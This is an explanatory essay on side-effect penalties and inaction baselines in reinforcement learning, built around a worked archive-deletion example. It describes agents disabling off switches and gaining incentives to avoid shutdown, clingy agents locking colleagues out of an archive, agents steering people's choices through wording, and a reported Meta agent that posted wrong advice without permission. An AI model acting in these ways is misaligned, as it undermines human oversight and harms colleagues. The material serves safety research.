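# Inaction baselines and delayed consequences that pass through other people's choices

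## Side-effect penalties and consequences that arrive through other people

A side-effect penalty is an amount that a designer subtracts from an AI agent's reward when the agent changes the world more than its task requires. Researchers also call it an impact measure or an impact regularizer. The idea comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which an agent learns by trial and error to collect as much of a numerical reward as it can. To set the penalty, the designer compares the actual world with a hypothetical one, usually one in which the agent does nothing. This comparison is fairly easy when the agent breaks something itself, but harder when the agent only tells somebody something and that person later causes the damage.

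*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016) gives the usual illustration. A robot earns reward for moving a box across a room, and a vase of water stands in its quickest path, so the robot will probably knock it over. The designer could subtract reward for a broken vase, but the robot might also short out a socket or damage a wall, and nobody can list every such disruption beforehand. A general penalty on change covers the unlisted ones too. It rests on the assumption that people have already arranged their surroundings more or less as they like them, so an incidental change is more likely to be bad than good. Amodei and colleagues treat change as a proxy for harm to other people's interests, which is what designers care about. A side effect that everybody welcomes needs no penalty.

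Some tasks cannot be done without irreversible change. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, set the vase beside an omelette. An agent can cross the room without breaking the vase if it spends a little more time, but it cannot make an omelette without breaking eggs. A flat ban on irreversible changes would save the vase and rule out the omelette, however much somebody wanted it. They therefore put a price on change. At each time step t the agent receives

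r(sₜ, aₜ) − β · d(sₜ₊₁; s′ₜ₊₁)

Here r is the task reward for taking action aₜ in state sₜ, and sₜ₊₁ is the resulting state. The baseline, s′ₜ₊₁, is the hypothetical state that the designer compares it with. The deviation measure d measures the difference between the two states, and β sets how much that difference counts against the task reward.

Suppose a broken vase and the broken eggs each count as a deviation of 1, the shortcut through the vase gains the agent 2 units of reward, and the omelette earns 50. Any β between 2 and 50 then gives the behaviour the designer wants. Below 2 the agent breaks the vase, and above 50 it never cooks. In real tasks the workable range may be much narrower. Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans, in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, point out that a designer who starts with a high β and lowers it in fixed steps can go straight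 from an agent that does nothing to one that acts unsafely. *RLVP* (2026), a study of penalties for rule violations during a task, reports that in the extreme case of a penalty with no reward for the outcome, task success fell to zero in every training run.

Armstrong and Levinstein (2015) proposed a similar formula earlier, in *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*. They wrote the agent's goal as U = u − μR, where u is the task, R is the impact and μ is the weight. They capped u so that no gain on the task could outweigh an unlimited impact. Versions of this idea now appear in work on language-model agents. *LCO* (2026) describes such an agent as pursuing a proxy reward while incurring a penalty for side effects at each step. According to *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026), however, researchers have studied unrequested changes by language-model agents mostly in evaluation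 and much less in training.

### Baselines and deviation measures

The simplest choice is the starting-state baseline, the state of the world when the agent began. It gives the agent a reason to resist every change, including changes that other people make. Krakovna and colleagues tested this in a gridworld, a small simulated world of squares, where a conveyor belt carries a dish of sushi towards a hungry person. With this baseline, two of the three deviation measures they tried led the agent to take the dish off the belt, although its task did not involve the sushi.

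The initial inaction baseline is the state the world would be in if the agent had done nothing since the start. The person eats the sushi in that world too, so the agent gains nothing by interfering. The stepwise inaction baseline is the state the world would be in if the agent had done nothing instead of its last action. *Conservative Agency* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019) introduced it, partly to remove an incentive for offsetting, which means undoing one's own earlier effect to bring the world back toward the baseline. Many effects are not yet visible one step after the action, so the stepwise baseline usually needs an inaction rollout, a simulation of what follows if the agent does nothing from a given state onward. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) notes that comparison with an inactive agent remains the typical approach in this literature.

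The deviation measure is a separate choice. One crude option checks only how hard it would be to get back to the baseline state. An agent that has broken one vase can never get back, so it already pays the maximum and pays nothing more for breaking another ninety-nine. Krakovna and colleagues proposed relative reachability instead, which counts how many possible states the agent has put out of reach:

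d(sₜ; s′ₜ) = (1/|S|) · Σₛ max(R(s′ₜ; s) − R(sₜ; s), 0)

S is the set of all states. R(x; s) measures how easily the agent can get from x to s. It is 1 if the agent is already at s, shrinks with each step needed to get there, and is 0 if s is unreachable. In the undiscounted version, it is 1 for any reachable state.

If a robot can stand at either end of a room and a vase can be whole or broken, there are four possible states. The robot can reach all four while the vase is whole, but only two once it breaks the vase, so the undiscounted deviation from a baseline with a whole vase is 2/4, or 0.5. With a second vase, there are eight states. Breaking one vase puts four of them out of reach, which again gives 0.5. Breaking both leaves only two within reach, which raises the deviation to 6/8, or 0.75.

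Attainable utility, the measure in *Conservative Agency*, uses goals instead of states. The designer supplies a set of auxiliary reward functions, which need not resemble anything people want, and the measure tracks how much the agent's ability to score on each one has changed. In the notation above, it averages |Vᵣ(s′ₜ) − Vᵣ(sₜ)| over the auxiliary functions r, where Vᵣ(s) is the most reward of kind r that the agent could collect from state s onward. Turner and colleagues generated these functions at random, thirty by default, and found that five were enough to produce cautious behaviour in one of their gridworlds. A broken vase interferes with every goal that involves vases, regardless of which of those goals the designer included.

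The two formulas also penalize different directions of change. Relative reachability uses "max(…, 0)", so it penalizes the agent for closing off options but not for opening them up. Attainable utility uses an absolute value, so it penalizes gains as well as losses. A designer can use either function with either reachability or attainable utility.

Penalizing an agent for gaining options, as well as for losing them, can discourage it from disabling its off switch. If doing nothing would lead to shutdown, an agent that disables the switch ends up with more options than the baseline, so a loss-only measure gives it no penalty. In tests by Turner and colleagues, the loss-only variant of attainable utility disabled the switch, while the any-change version with rollouts left it alone. Krakovna and colleagues found the same split in a similar test with the initial inaction baseline, but they add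 that an any-change measure also hinders improvements. In practice, designers still disagree about whether to penalize gains. *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* (2025) adopts the stepwise baseline but penalizes only negative effects.

Neither form specifies which changes matter to people. Lindner and colleagues imagine an agent that runs a chemical plant and is penalised for the mass of waste it releases. It will favour a reaction that produces a little toxic waste over one that produces a lot of harmless oxygen, and no value of β fixes this. Krakovna said in a 2021 AXRP podcast interview that a useful measure probably has to contain some information about human preferences.

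### Delays that come from physics and delays that come from people

Many effects are delayed. *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of an agent that drops a vase from a high-rise building. The vase breaks some seconds after the agent releases it. Only gravity operates in between, so an agent with a decent model of falling objects can predict the whole effect when it lets go.

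A mediated consequence is one that occurs only because another person then chooses to act. It can arrive as late as the broken vase, but it depends on a decision, and decisions vary in ways that falling objects do not, such as how well informed they are. Somebody who deletes a file knowing exactly what it contains is much more plausibly responsible for the loss than somebody who trusted a wrong label.

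The person may also be unpredictable. Armstrong and Levinstein describe an AI that makes breakfast on election day for a capricious voter. He votes for Alice instead of Bob partly because he gets apricots instead of biscuits, and Alice wins. The effect is large, but they argue that it should not count as high impact, because many other small things could have swung an election that close. They would penalize only changes that somebody could predict in advance. That works for the voter, but it is less clear what to do about a person whose behaviour has known odds. Krakovna raised such a case on AXRP, in which there is a 10% chance that someone walks in and eats the sushi. If the person comes, the agent should leave the dish alone, and if nobody comes, it should still not destroy it. Since an average over the two possibilities describes neither, she wanted to compare against the specific events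 that would have happened, but said she had no satisfying way to define them outside a simulator.

An agent can also steer other people's decisions. If it can predict how a colleague will react to different wordings, it can choose the one that leads the colleague to delete a file, without touching the file itself. The argument from the capricious voter doesn't excuse the agent here, because the reaction is predictable as a result of the agent arranging it.

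A case at Meta in March 2026 shows how consequences can arrive through other people in ordinary work. An employee asked a technical question on an internal forum, and another engineer used an AI agent to analyse it. The agent posted a wrong answer without the engineer's permission. NDTV's *Rogue AI Agent At Meta Exposes Sensitive Data* reports that an employee followed the answer and made company and user data visible to unauthorised staff for about two hours. Meta gave the incident its second-highest severity rating, and *Meta AI agent exposes sensitive data in internal leak* (Knowles, 2026) reports that the company confirmed the faulty guidance.

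People disagreed at once about who had caused the exposure. Meta's spokesperson said that no user data was mishandled, that the agent had only answered a question, and that the engineer could have avoided the exposure by knowing better or making other checks. Nik Kairinos, who runs an AI safety company, drew the opposite lesson in ITPro's *Meta engineer trusted advice from an AI agent*, saying that the agent needed no special access to cause a breach, only a human who trusted its output. Lawyers would call this a dispute about proximate cause, meaning whether a cause is close enough to the harm to carry liability. A designer who wanted to penalise the agent would also need to know how likely the employee was to make the same mistake without the agent's answer, which these accounts do not include.

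The published experiments are of little help here because their simulated people make no decisions. The person in the sushi gridworld eats whatever reaches the end of the belt, and one of the gridworlds in *Conservative Agency* has a person who paces back and forth. For the purposes of a penalty, these people are equivalent to falling vases. Turner and colleagues say that the stepwise baseline is meant to allow for the responses of humans in the environment, but none of their gridworlds contains a person whose response depends on what the agent has told them.

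### The archive example

In a small invented example, an agent has a task that lasts ten steps. At step 1, the task requires it to post a notice telling colleagues that an archive has a new copy and that nobody needs the old one any more. But the new copy is incomplete. At step 4, a colleague decides whether to delete the old copy. Deleting it permanently destroys the material missing from the new copy, a loss of 10 units. If the colleague keeps the old copy, nothing is lost.

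With the notice, the chance that the colleague deletes the old copy is 0.6. Without it, the chance is 0.1, since people sometimes clear out old files unprompted. At step 2 the agent may post a correction, which brings the chance back to 0.1.

The expected loss is the sum of each outcome's loss multiplied by its probability. With the notice and no correction, it is 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6 units. Without the notice, it is 0.1 × 10 + 0.9 × 0 = 1 unit. With the notice and a correction, it is also 1 unit.

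| What the agent posts | Chance of deletion at step 4 | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.1 | 1 |
| The notice | 0.6 | 6 |
| The notice, then the correction | 0.1 | 1 |

Posting the notice is like breaking the eggs for the omelette, since the agent cannot do its task without it. The deletion is like breaking the vase, because the task does not require it and the correction offers a way to avoid it. But the colleague makes the final choice, based on a false statement that looking inside the new copy would have exposed. The actual loss is also never the expected 6 units. After step 4, it is 10 units if the old copy is gone and zero if the copy is still there.

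## Specifying what happens if the agent does nothing

In the archive example, the colleague deletes the old copy with probability 0.1 if the agent posts no notice. That figure depends on why there is no notice. The office may never have had an agent, the agent may have gone silent, or it may be doing its usual work but have left out this one message. People respond differently in each case, so the designer must choose one before calculating any penalty. Environmental reviewers face a similar choice when they describe the "no-action alternative" to a project.

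Armstrong and Levinstein compare the actual world with one in which nobody ever succeeded in switching the agent on. Later work mostly uses a policy of noops, actions that do nothing for one time step. The baseline can also be an ordinary routine, such as keeping a car on the road. Krakovna and colleagues allow this in their work on future tasks, where the baseline is a default course of action and doing nothing is only one example.

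### An agent that nobody switched on

Armstrong and Levinstein use a piece of hardware to make their definition of low impact exact. The signal that starts the AI travels along a wire through an unstable gas, which has a tiny chance of interrupting it. X is the event that the signal gets through, and not-X is the event that the gas blocks it. The AI has a low impact if the likely future given X is not too different from the likely future given not-X. They need the gas because the definition uses conditional probabilities, which are undefined when the event conditioned on has no chance of happening. But designers also want to use the AI, so they would make X almost certain.

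The more reliable the wire, the more surprised people will be when it fails. Armstrong and Levinstein admit in a footnote that the operators would probably try turning the AI on again. They might also build another one. In either case, the not-X world soon contains an agent doing the same things, and the comparison shows little difference. The footnote mentions possible ways to make the AI disregard these later attempts but does not work them out.

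In the archive example, the baseline's 0.1 chance of deletion assumes that nobody steps in when the agent does nothing. Suppose instead that the operators notice the silence and restart the agent with probability q, early enough for it to post the same notice before step 4. The chance of deletion in the baseline is then 0.1 × (1 − q) + 0.6 × q, and the expected loss is 1 + 5q units. Since the expected loss with the notice is 6, the agent's charge is 5 × (1 − q). The charge is 5 if nobody ever restarts the agent, 1 if q is 0.8, and 0 if a restart is certain. The agent is therefore charged less for the same misleading notice when its operators are more diligent.

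Colleagues who are used to getting a notice after every successful copy may also take a missing one to mean that the copying failed, and look after the old archive more carefully. The chance of deletion in the baseline would then fall below 0.1, and the agent's penalty would rise above 5.

To limit such reactions, Armstrong and Levinstein suggest putting the AI in a sealed box that hides whether it is running. The box is meant to keep people's behaviour the same in either case, so that any visible impact comes from the AI's decisions and not from its existence. Boxes in other proposals are meant to confine the AI. Because a coherent message from the AI would reveal that it is running, Armstrong and Levinstein also consider adding a substitute to the box, such as a person, a chatbot or a random selection of internet messages, which would send something if the AI did not start. This gives the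 AI a reason to imitate the substitute perfectly and do nothing more.

They also consider leaving the AI's message out of the penalty, but warn that the message could still be very dangerous. For an agent whose job is to post notices, that exemption would cover nearly everything it does.

A standard model of an agent's environment has one table of transition probabilities for each action the agent can take. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance*, by Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, adds a separate table for the world without the agent, so that absence is not an action. In the paper's gridworld, people gradually move the world towards a state they like. With no agent, the world moves one step closer to that state with probability 0.8 at each time step. With an agent, the action nearest to a noop is "stay", which leaves the world unchanged.

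They calculate that the world without an agent is worth about 7.8 units, of which 4.1 come from the state people have already reached and 3.7 from the improvements they go on to make. An agent that always chose "stay" would therefore be worth only 4.1. People would lose almost half the value because the agent occupies the position from which they would otherwise have acted. Similarly, if an office archive's caretaker moved to another job when the agent arrived, an agent that does nothing would leave the archive with no caretaker. If nobody had installed the agent, the old caretaker would still be there.

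### An agent that issues noops

Krakovna and colleagues assume that a noop has the same effect as turning the agent off for that time step. A noop is easier to use than event not-X, since a simulator can apply it in any state without constructing a history in which the agent never existed. However, a noop is not quite equivalent to event not-X because, as Lindner and colleagues point out, the mere presence of an agent can influence its surroundings.

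The definition fails when the agent is already controlling something. Krakovna and colleagues give the example of an agent driving a car along a winding road, where a noop at almost any moment would cause a crash. If the agent spills coffee in the car, it receives no penalty, because the crash would have spilled the coffee anyway.

This problem is worst for the stepwise inaction baseline, which assumes a noop after every step. But Lindner and colleagues show that the initial inaction baseline can also fail if the agent takes over from a human driver while the car is moving, because doing nothing from the start would then cause a crash. Event not-X gives a more sensible answer here, since the human would have kept driving if nobody had switched the agent on.

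Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, made a broader version of this objection in an online discussion with Krakovna about how to measure an agent's impact on a person. Krakovna had suggested stepwise inaction as the natural baseline. Shah replied that on a busy road this means comparing normal driving with every other driver falling comatose. That would cause many accidents and traffic jams, so by this measure the other drivers constantly have a huge impact on each motorist simply by continuing to drive.

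Krakovna answered that the initial inaction baseline avoids this because it compares the other drivers with drivers who never left their garages. Shah objected that it is unclear when the baseline should begin for a person, whereas an episode in reinforcement learning has an obvious starting point. Shah also objected that the roads in that baseline would be permanently empty, so every motorist would count as affected by not being able to drive at 120 mph.

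### When somebody dies by default

An inaction baseline can include serious harm. *Tradeoff between desirable properties for baseline choices in impact measures* (Krakovna, posting as Vika, 2020) describes a self-driving car that has accelerated towards a red light while a pedestrian is crossing. If the agent now does nothing (a noop), the car hits the pedestrian. In the comments, adamShimi asked whether a penalty should take into account how good the baseline itself is, since the baseline is only sometimes what ought to happen.

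Krakovna replied that the baseline describes what happens by default, not what should happen. It is meant to filter out effects that the agent did not cause, so that the agent has no reason to interfere with them. Specifying what should happen would usually take human input for each new environment, which these penalties are designed to avoid.

The reader still objected that killing someone by doing nothing seemed different from other inaction. Krakovna compared the case to an agent that nobody deploys. If someone dies in the meantime, she argued, the agent is not responsible for the death, and the death is not part of its impact. She thought the intuition came partly from the word "killing", and asked whether the question would still arise without it.

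Her answer works when the agent is a bystander. If a pedestrian steps in front of somebody else's car, the death occurs with or without the agent, and penalizing the agent for it would push it to intervene in everything. But the answer doesn't work in her own example, where the car is moving because the agent accelerated and would still be parked if nobody had deployed the agent. Doing nothing at the crossing is therefore different from never having been there, and only a death that would have happened without the agent there supports the claim that the agent is not responsible.

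The reader then suggested comparing both braking and doing nothing with the present moment, in which the pedestrian is alive. Alexander Turner, who introduced the stepwise baseline, said he liked this idea but it would give the agent a strong incentive to avoid being shut down. The agent is running now, so letting somebody switch it off would count as a large change. He suggested instead training a "dumber" policy to represent what normally happens, and using that in place of noops.

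### An agent that follows an ordinary routine

Turner suggests a baseline in which the agent does the usual thing instead of nothing. For the car on the winding road, Krakovna and colleagues give the example of following the road. The coffee then stays in its cup in the baseline, so the agent is penalized for spilling it. They add that it is hard to define such a routine independently of the task. Lindner and colleagues suggest that experts could design a safe policy for each setting, but this takes time and is not always feasible. They consider it an open problem that must be solved before anyone can use these penalties for tasks that need continuous control.

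Shah proposed comparing what the agent did with what people expected it to do. In simple cases this gives the same answer as stepwise inaction. Nobody expects a particular stranger to steal their wallet, so the theft counts in full under either baseline. Shah's baseline gives a much better answer for driving, because people expect other drivers to drive normally. Normal driving then has almost no impact, while a driver who did fall comatose and cause an accident would have a large one.

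Krakovna replied that this is also a counterfactual, since somebody has to work out how the world would have unfolded if it had gone as expected. Working that out takes a lot of information from people, which is subjective and hard to collect, and a person's expectations may not even be consistent. For example, somebody can be surprised by a friend's behaviour and also feel they should have seen it coming. Shah largely agreed. He had meant to describe what people would call an impact, and saw no clear way to turn it into code. He thought there might be no natural baseline.

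What the colleagues expected in the archive notice example can fairly be described in two ways, which lead to different penalties. If they expected the agent to post a notice after copying, the notice is part of the baseline and the agent is not penalized for it, even though it is false. If they expected a true notice, they learn in the baseline that the new copy is incomplete, and the agent is penalized for the whole effect of misleading them.

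Using an ordinary routine as the baseline also lets an operator cheat. An operator who can choose the routine after seeing the penalty will choose one that makes the agent look harmless. *Foundations of a Time-Consistent Counterfactual Actuarial Runtime for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026), which proposes pricing AI agents' actions roughly as an insurer would, addresses this with a contract that specifies a safe default in advance for each action the agent intends. The default is the action that serves the same intent while committing the agent to as little as possible in the outside world, and the operator cannot change it later.

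For the archive, the safe default might be to send the notice to a manager as a draft. The agent would then be penalized for the difference between posting and drafting. This avoids the crash on the winding road, since the contract can specify a more sensible default than letting go of the wheel. But the size of the penalty then depends on how well the people who wrote the contract predicted what the manager would do with the draft.

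### Simulating the same people twice

Whichever definition the designer picks, the comparison requires predicting what people do in two versions of events. A simulator usually settles uncertain decisions with random draws. For example, it can draw a number u between 0 and 1 and have the colleague delete the old copy if u is below the chance of deletion.

Suppose that the agent does nothing, and the designer uses the initial inaction baseline with a loss-only measure, which charges only when the actual world is worse than the baseline. The agent behaves identically in both runs, so the charge should be zero. But if each run has its own draw, the colleague may delete the old copy in the actual run and keep it in the baseline run. This happens with probability 0.1 × 0.9, and the difference is then 10 units, so the expected charge is

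0.1 × 0.9 × 10 = 0.9

The agent receives this penalty again at every step after the decision, because the two runs remain different. If both runs use the same random draw, the colleague does the same thing in each and the penalty is 0.

| What the agent does | Charge per step, shared draws | Charge per step, independent draws |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 0.9 |
| Posts the notice | 5 | 5.4 |
| Posts the notice, then the correction | 0 | 0.9 |
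| Locks the archive so that nobody can delete it | 0 | 0 |

With shared draws, the notice makes a difference only when u lies between 0.1 and 0.6, so the charge is 0.5 × 10 = 5. With independent draws, the charge is 0.6 × 0.9 × 10 = 5.4. The extra 0.4 is a small error, but the last row shows a worse problem. Under independent draws, the agent lowers its charge by 0.9 at every step by locking its colleagues out of their own archive, an incentive that shared draws remove. Locking them out is an example of clinginess, an agent's tendency to stop other people from changing things because it would be charged for the changes.

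Comparing the actual outcome with an average baseline does not help. The average loss in the baseline is 1 unit. A deletion loses 9 units more than that and happens with probability 0.1, so the expected penalty is again 0.9. Averaging the actual outcomes too reduces the penalty for doing nothing to zero, but it hides real harm. An agent could lock the archive and then destroy the old copy itself one time in ten, and the averages would still match.

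In their future-task work, Krakovna and colleagues reward an agent for staying able to carry out possible later tasks, but they wanted to avoid rewarding it for protecting options that would have disappeared anyway. They therefore set the credit for a task at γ^max(N, N′), where N is the number of steps the agent would need to complete it, N′ is the number needed from the baseline state, and γ is a number below 1 that makes slower completion worth less. Since max(N, N′) is never smaller than N′, the credit cannot exceed γ^N′. In a world without randomness, doing nothing earns exactly γ^N′, so the agent cannot gain by interfering.

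The last step of this argument fails when outcomes are random. Suppose the later task is to read the material that the new copy lacks, and ignore the time it takes. If the agent does nothing and the draws are independent, the old copy survives in both runs with probability 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. If the agent locks the archive, that probability is 0.9. With a loss of 10 units at stake, the increase of 0.09 gives an expected gain of 0.9 units, the same as before.

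The supplement to the 2020 paper includes the example Krakovna gave on AXRP of a visitor with a 10% chance of walking in, but this time the visitor knocks over a vase. Krakovna and colleagues conclude there that doing nothing should be the best policy for each random seed separately. The seed is the number that determines all of a simulator's later random draws. Like Krakovna on the podcast, they see no clear way to ensure this outside a simulator.

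A real colleague has no random seed to reuse, so once she has read the notice and decided, nobody can rerun the morning without the notice. The designer can compare her real decision with a simulated one, but those are two separate draws, so the spurious 0.9 reappears. The designer can instead compare two simulations before she decides, but then the penalty depends entirely on the simulator.

Reusing the seed, an instance of what statisticians call common random numbers, can go wrong even in a simulator. *Realizing Common Random Numbers* (2026) explains that the technique works only if the same position in the sequence of draws corresponds to the same event in both runs. Suppose the notice prompts a second colleague to consider replying, and the simulator uses a draw to decide whether he does. Every later draw then shifts by one place, so the first colleague's decision depends on a number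 that was used for a different event in the other run.

The remedy is to give every event its own random number. *Noise-free comparison of stochastic agent-based simulations using common random numbers* (2024) does this for epidemic models, with separate random numbers for each decision by each simulated person at each time step. A vaccination programme can then change whether one person is infected without changing the random numbers used for everyone else.

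Simulated people increasingly run on language models, where the randomness lies in the choice of each word. The model scores every candidate word, and one way to sample is to add random Gumbel noise to each score and pick the word with the highest total. *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation From Language Models* (2024) describes how to recover noise that could have produced a finished text, then reuse it after changing the model. *Gumbel Machine* (2026) applies this method to student essays by recovering the noise behind an essay, changing the target score in the prompt and generating the essay again. A designer could do the same with a simulated colleague by removing the notice from the prompt and keeping the noise.

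This recovers only the model's noise, though, and nothing about the real colleague. Using one u for both runs also assumes that everybody who would have deleted the archive unprompted would still delete it after the notice. Some of them may instead keep it because the notice made them careful. The probabilities of 0.1 and 0.6 are consistent with anything from 50% to 60% of colleagues deleting the archive only because of the notice, so the correct charge could be anywhere from 5 to 6. No experiment can narrow this range on its own, since nobody can observe the same person making the same decision both with and without the notice.

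### Effects that nobody could have predicted

Using shared random draws also gives bad results when events are chaotic. Suppose a simulator runs the capricious voter's election day twice with the same draws, once with apricots and once with biscuits. Alice wins one run and Bob wins the other, so the agent is penalized for a change of government because it served apricots.

Armstrong and Levinstein avoid this by comparing probabilities instead of particular outcomes. They describe each possible world w by a long list of measurements, V_w, and one of their proposed penalties is

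R = max over w of |P(V_w | X) − P(V_w | not-X)|

R is the largest amount by which switching on the AI changes the probability of any set of measurements. If the AI cannot tell which way the voter will go, its estimate of Alice's chances is about the same with apricots as with biscuits, so the choice of breakfast adds almost nothing to R. The AI can therefore still make breakfast, which it could not do if it had to avoid every act with unpredictable consequences.

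A penalty on probabilities still penalizes the archive notice, because the notice predictably makes deletion more likely. It needs no random seed and doesn't penalize inaction. But it has the same weakness as averages, since it cannot distinguish between a colleague and an agent who each delete the archive one time in ten.

The measurements also have to include what matters. Armstrong and Levinstein suggest using millions or billions of them, such as the air pressure in Dhaka and the Shanghai stock exchange's closing numbers, to catch an AI that is taking over the world. None of those would detect a missing archive. Lindner and colleagues agree that the description should not be too detailed, and say that an agent forecasting online sales should not model each customer separately. But in the archive example, the whole loss depends on one person.

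The size of the penalty also depends on how well the AI predicts. Armstrong and Levinstein note that when an AI has difficulty predicting something, its two probabilities tend to be close together. They see this as an advantage because it separates accidental effects from deliberate ones. But it also means that an agent with a poor understanding of its colleagues is penalized less for misleading them. A designer can keep the agent from benefiting from its own ignorance by having a separate model make the predictions. Lindner and colleagues describe the reverse problem, in which an agent that can predict the detailed consequences of everything it does is penalized for everything and stops acting.

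### How well models predict individual people

That separate model would have to be good at predicting what particular people do. Researchers published several tests of this in 2026, and the results vary widely by the kind of decision.

| Test | What the model predicts | Result |
|---|---|---|
| COGENT | A person's exact next action on a computer | 59.8% correct |
| Inverse Theory of Mind | A web user's exact next action | 25.69% correct |
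| LongNAP | What a phone user does next | 17.1% of predictions a good match |

The highest figure comes from *COGENT* (2026), a system built to simulate computer users. It named the right type of action, such as a click or a scroll, 84.1% of the time, while the two systems it competed with reached 52.2% and 53.7%. In *Inverse Theory of Mind Modeling for Content Recommendation* (2026), Claude Opus 4.6 had to predict 985 actions by 15 web users, using a description of each person that the system had inferred.

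In *Learning Next Action Predictors from Human-Computer Interaction*, Shaikh, Teutschbein and colleagues (2026) recorded a month of phone use by 20 people. Their model, LongNAP, predicts a series of actions, and another model scores how closely the prediction resembles what the person really did. When LongNAP was highly confident, 26% of its predictions were a good match. That is respectable, since people can do thousands of things with a phone at any moment, but it is far from the accuracy that a case like the archive needs.

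Deleting an archive is a yes-or-no decision, and models have predicted such decisions poorly, even though they ought to be easier. *Towards Real-world Human Behavior Simulation* (Chen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested models on three months of records from 200 users of the Chinese video platform Kuaishou. The models had to predict, for example, whether a user would like or share a video. Most scored no more than 40% on F1, a measure that falls when a model predicts actions that don't happen or misses actions that do. The best model overall, Claude-4.5-Opus, scored 44.55 across all the tasks.

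Chen and colleagues also traced what led to 180 important decisions, such as purchases, and found that more than 60% depended on cues from over three days earlier. A simulator given only the notice and the few minutes after it would miss much of what leads somebody to delete an archive.

Their models also consistently overestimated how often people act. This error lowers the agent's penalty. Suppose a model puts the chance of an unprompted deletion at 0.3 instead of 0.1, but correctly puts the chance after the notice at 0.6. The penalty falls from 5 units to 3 because the model overestimates how often the colleague would delete the archive anyway. With shared draws, the penalty for doing nothing is still zero, since the same error appears in both runs. A test that checks only whether an idle agent's penalty is zero would not detect the error.

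A model can also do well on average while carrying almost no information about individuals. Wang, Hunt and colleagues (2026), in *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?*, studied digital twins, language models that imitate particular people. Each twin drew on more than 500 of its person's earlier answers, from a dataset that another team published in 2025. The twins predicted 71.7% of held-out answers correctly, about 88% of the consistency people show when they answer the same questions again.

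Wang and colleagues then used 12 behavioural experiments to test whether the twins predicted which people would respond more or less strongly than average. The median correlation was 0.028, where 1 would be perfect prediction and 0 would be no information. In the experiment on framing, which tests how people react to different wordings of the same choice, the average effect was fairly close, at 0.941 for the twins and 0.761 for the real people, but the correlation for individuals was only 0.003. *Large Language Models as Digital Twins* (2026) found something similar in personality questionnaires, where models with a low average error often gave answers close to those of a typical person.

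Some of the averages were wrong as well. In the experiment on sunk costs, the real effect was −0.620, but the twins showed 0.908, which is in the opposite direction. A simulator that made the same mistake about the notice would predict fewer deletions after the notice, and a loss-only penalty would then be zero. Stronger models have come out since these tests and may do better, but the improvement is uneven. In a further study of political attitudes by Wang and colleagues, the correlation for individuals rose from 0.190 to 0.222 between GPT-4.1-mini and GPT-5.4, and fell slightly between two versions of Qwen.

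A penalty on probabilities can tolerate some of this, because it requires only the chance that a colleague deletes the archive, not a prediction of what each colleague will do. Office records may provide the probability without a notice, with no need to simulate people. If staff cleared out one in ten old archives in years when nobody posted a notice, 0.1 is a reasonable estimate. The 0.6 with the notice is harder to estimate, because it depends on how the people who see this particular notice interpret it.

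## Comparing with a world in which the agent never acted

To apply the initial inaction baseline, a designer simulates a second world that starts at the same moment as the real one, but in which the agent never acts. At each step, the designer compares the current states of the two worlds. For the archive example, we assume a loss-only measure, shared random draws and a β of 1.

The notice goes up at step 1, but both worlds still contain the old copy until step 4, so the agent incurs no penalty for steps 1 to 3. At step 4 the colleague decides, and the expected excess loss becomes 5 units. Nothing restores the missing material afterwards, so the expected difference stays at 5 units until the task ends at step 10.

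### Paying once or paying at every step

The formula that Krakovna and colleagues used in 2018 subtracts the penalty at every step, so the agent loses an average of 5 units at each of the seven steps from 4 to 10, or 35 in total. In half of the runs, the notice makes the difference, and the agent's penalty is 10 units at each step, or 70 in total, even though the office loses the archive only once. In the other half, there is no penalty.

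| What the agent posts | Difference at each of steps 4 to 10 | Total if it pays at every step | Total if it pays once, at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| The notice | 5 | 35 | 5 |
| The notice, then the correction | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The total of 35 units depends on when the deletion happens and how long the task lasts as much as on the harm. If the task lasted 100 steps, the total would be 485. An agent could also cut its total from 35 to 5 by persuading the colleague to delay her decision until step 10, even if she were just as likely to delete the archive then.

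Turner and colleagues object to this baseline partly because the agent pays for the same action many times, and *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* gives the same reason for preferring the stepwise baseline in 2025. But a designer can avoid the repetition without changing the baseline. The simplest way is to charge once, at the end. In their future-task work, Krakovna and colleagues get nearly the same result by weighting each ordinary step by 1 − γ and the last step by 1, where γ is the discount factor, a number just below 1. With these weights, the discounted total for the archive is

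5 × [(1 − γ)(γ⁴ + γ⁵ + … + γ⁹) + γ¹⁰] = 5γ⁴

or about 4.8 units if γ is 0.99.

Naiff and Goel (2023) describe another scheme in *Low-impact agency*, which penalizes the agent for the change in the deviation since the previous step. Ignoring the discount, the penalty is 5 units at step 4 and zero afterwards. If somebody restored the material at step 8, the agent would gain 5 units, cancelling the earlier penalty, so the total depends only on how the world looks at the end.

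A single penalty at the end works poorly when harm accumulates over time. Suppose the notice led a colleague to take a shared calendar offline at step 4, and somebody restored it at step 10. Staff would have no calendar for six steps, but the penalty at the end would be zero. Penalizing the agent at every step suits that kind of harm. In the archive example, the 10 units stand for one permanent loss, so 5 is the better total.

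### A reason to correct mistakes

With either way of applying the penalty, the agent can bring its total to zero by posting the correction at step 2. The main argument for the initial inaction baseline is that an agent that has set up a delayed harm, for example by leaving a door open, still has a reason to prevent it. Krakovna and colleagues recommend the baseline on these grounds, and Krakovna, posting as Vika, makes the same argument about the self-driving car that has accelerated towards a red light.

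The strength of that reason depends on how the penalty is applied. Suppose posting the correction takes time and so reduces the agent's task reward. An agent penalized at every step would give up as much as 35 units of reward to prevent an expected loss of 5, while an agent penalized once, at the end, would give up at most 5, which is the correction's value to the office. The agent must also post the correction before the colleague decides, because a correction after step 4 cannot recover anything that was lost.

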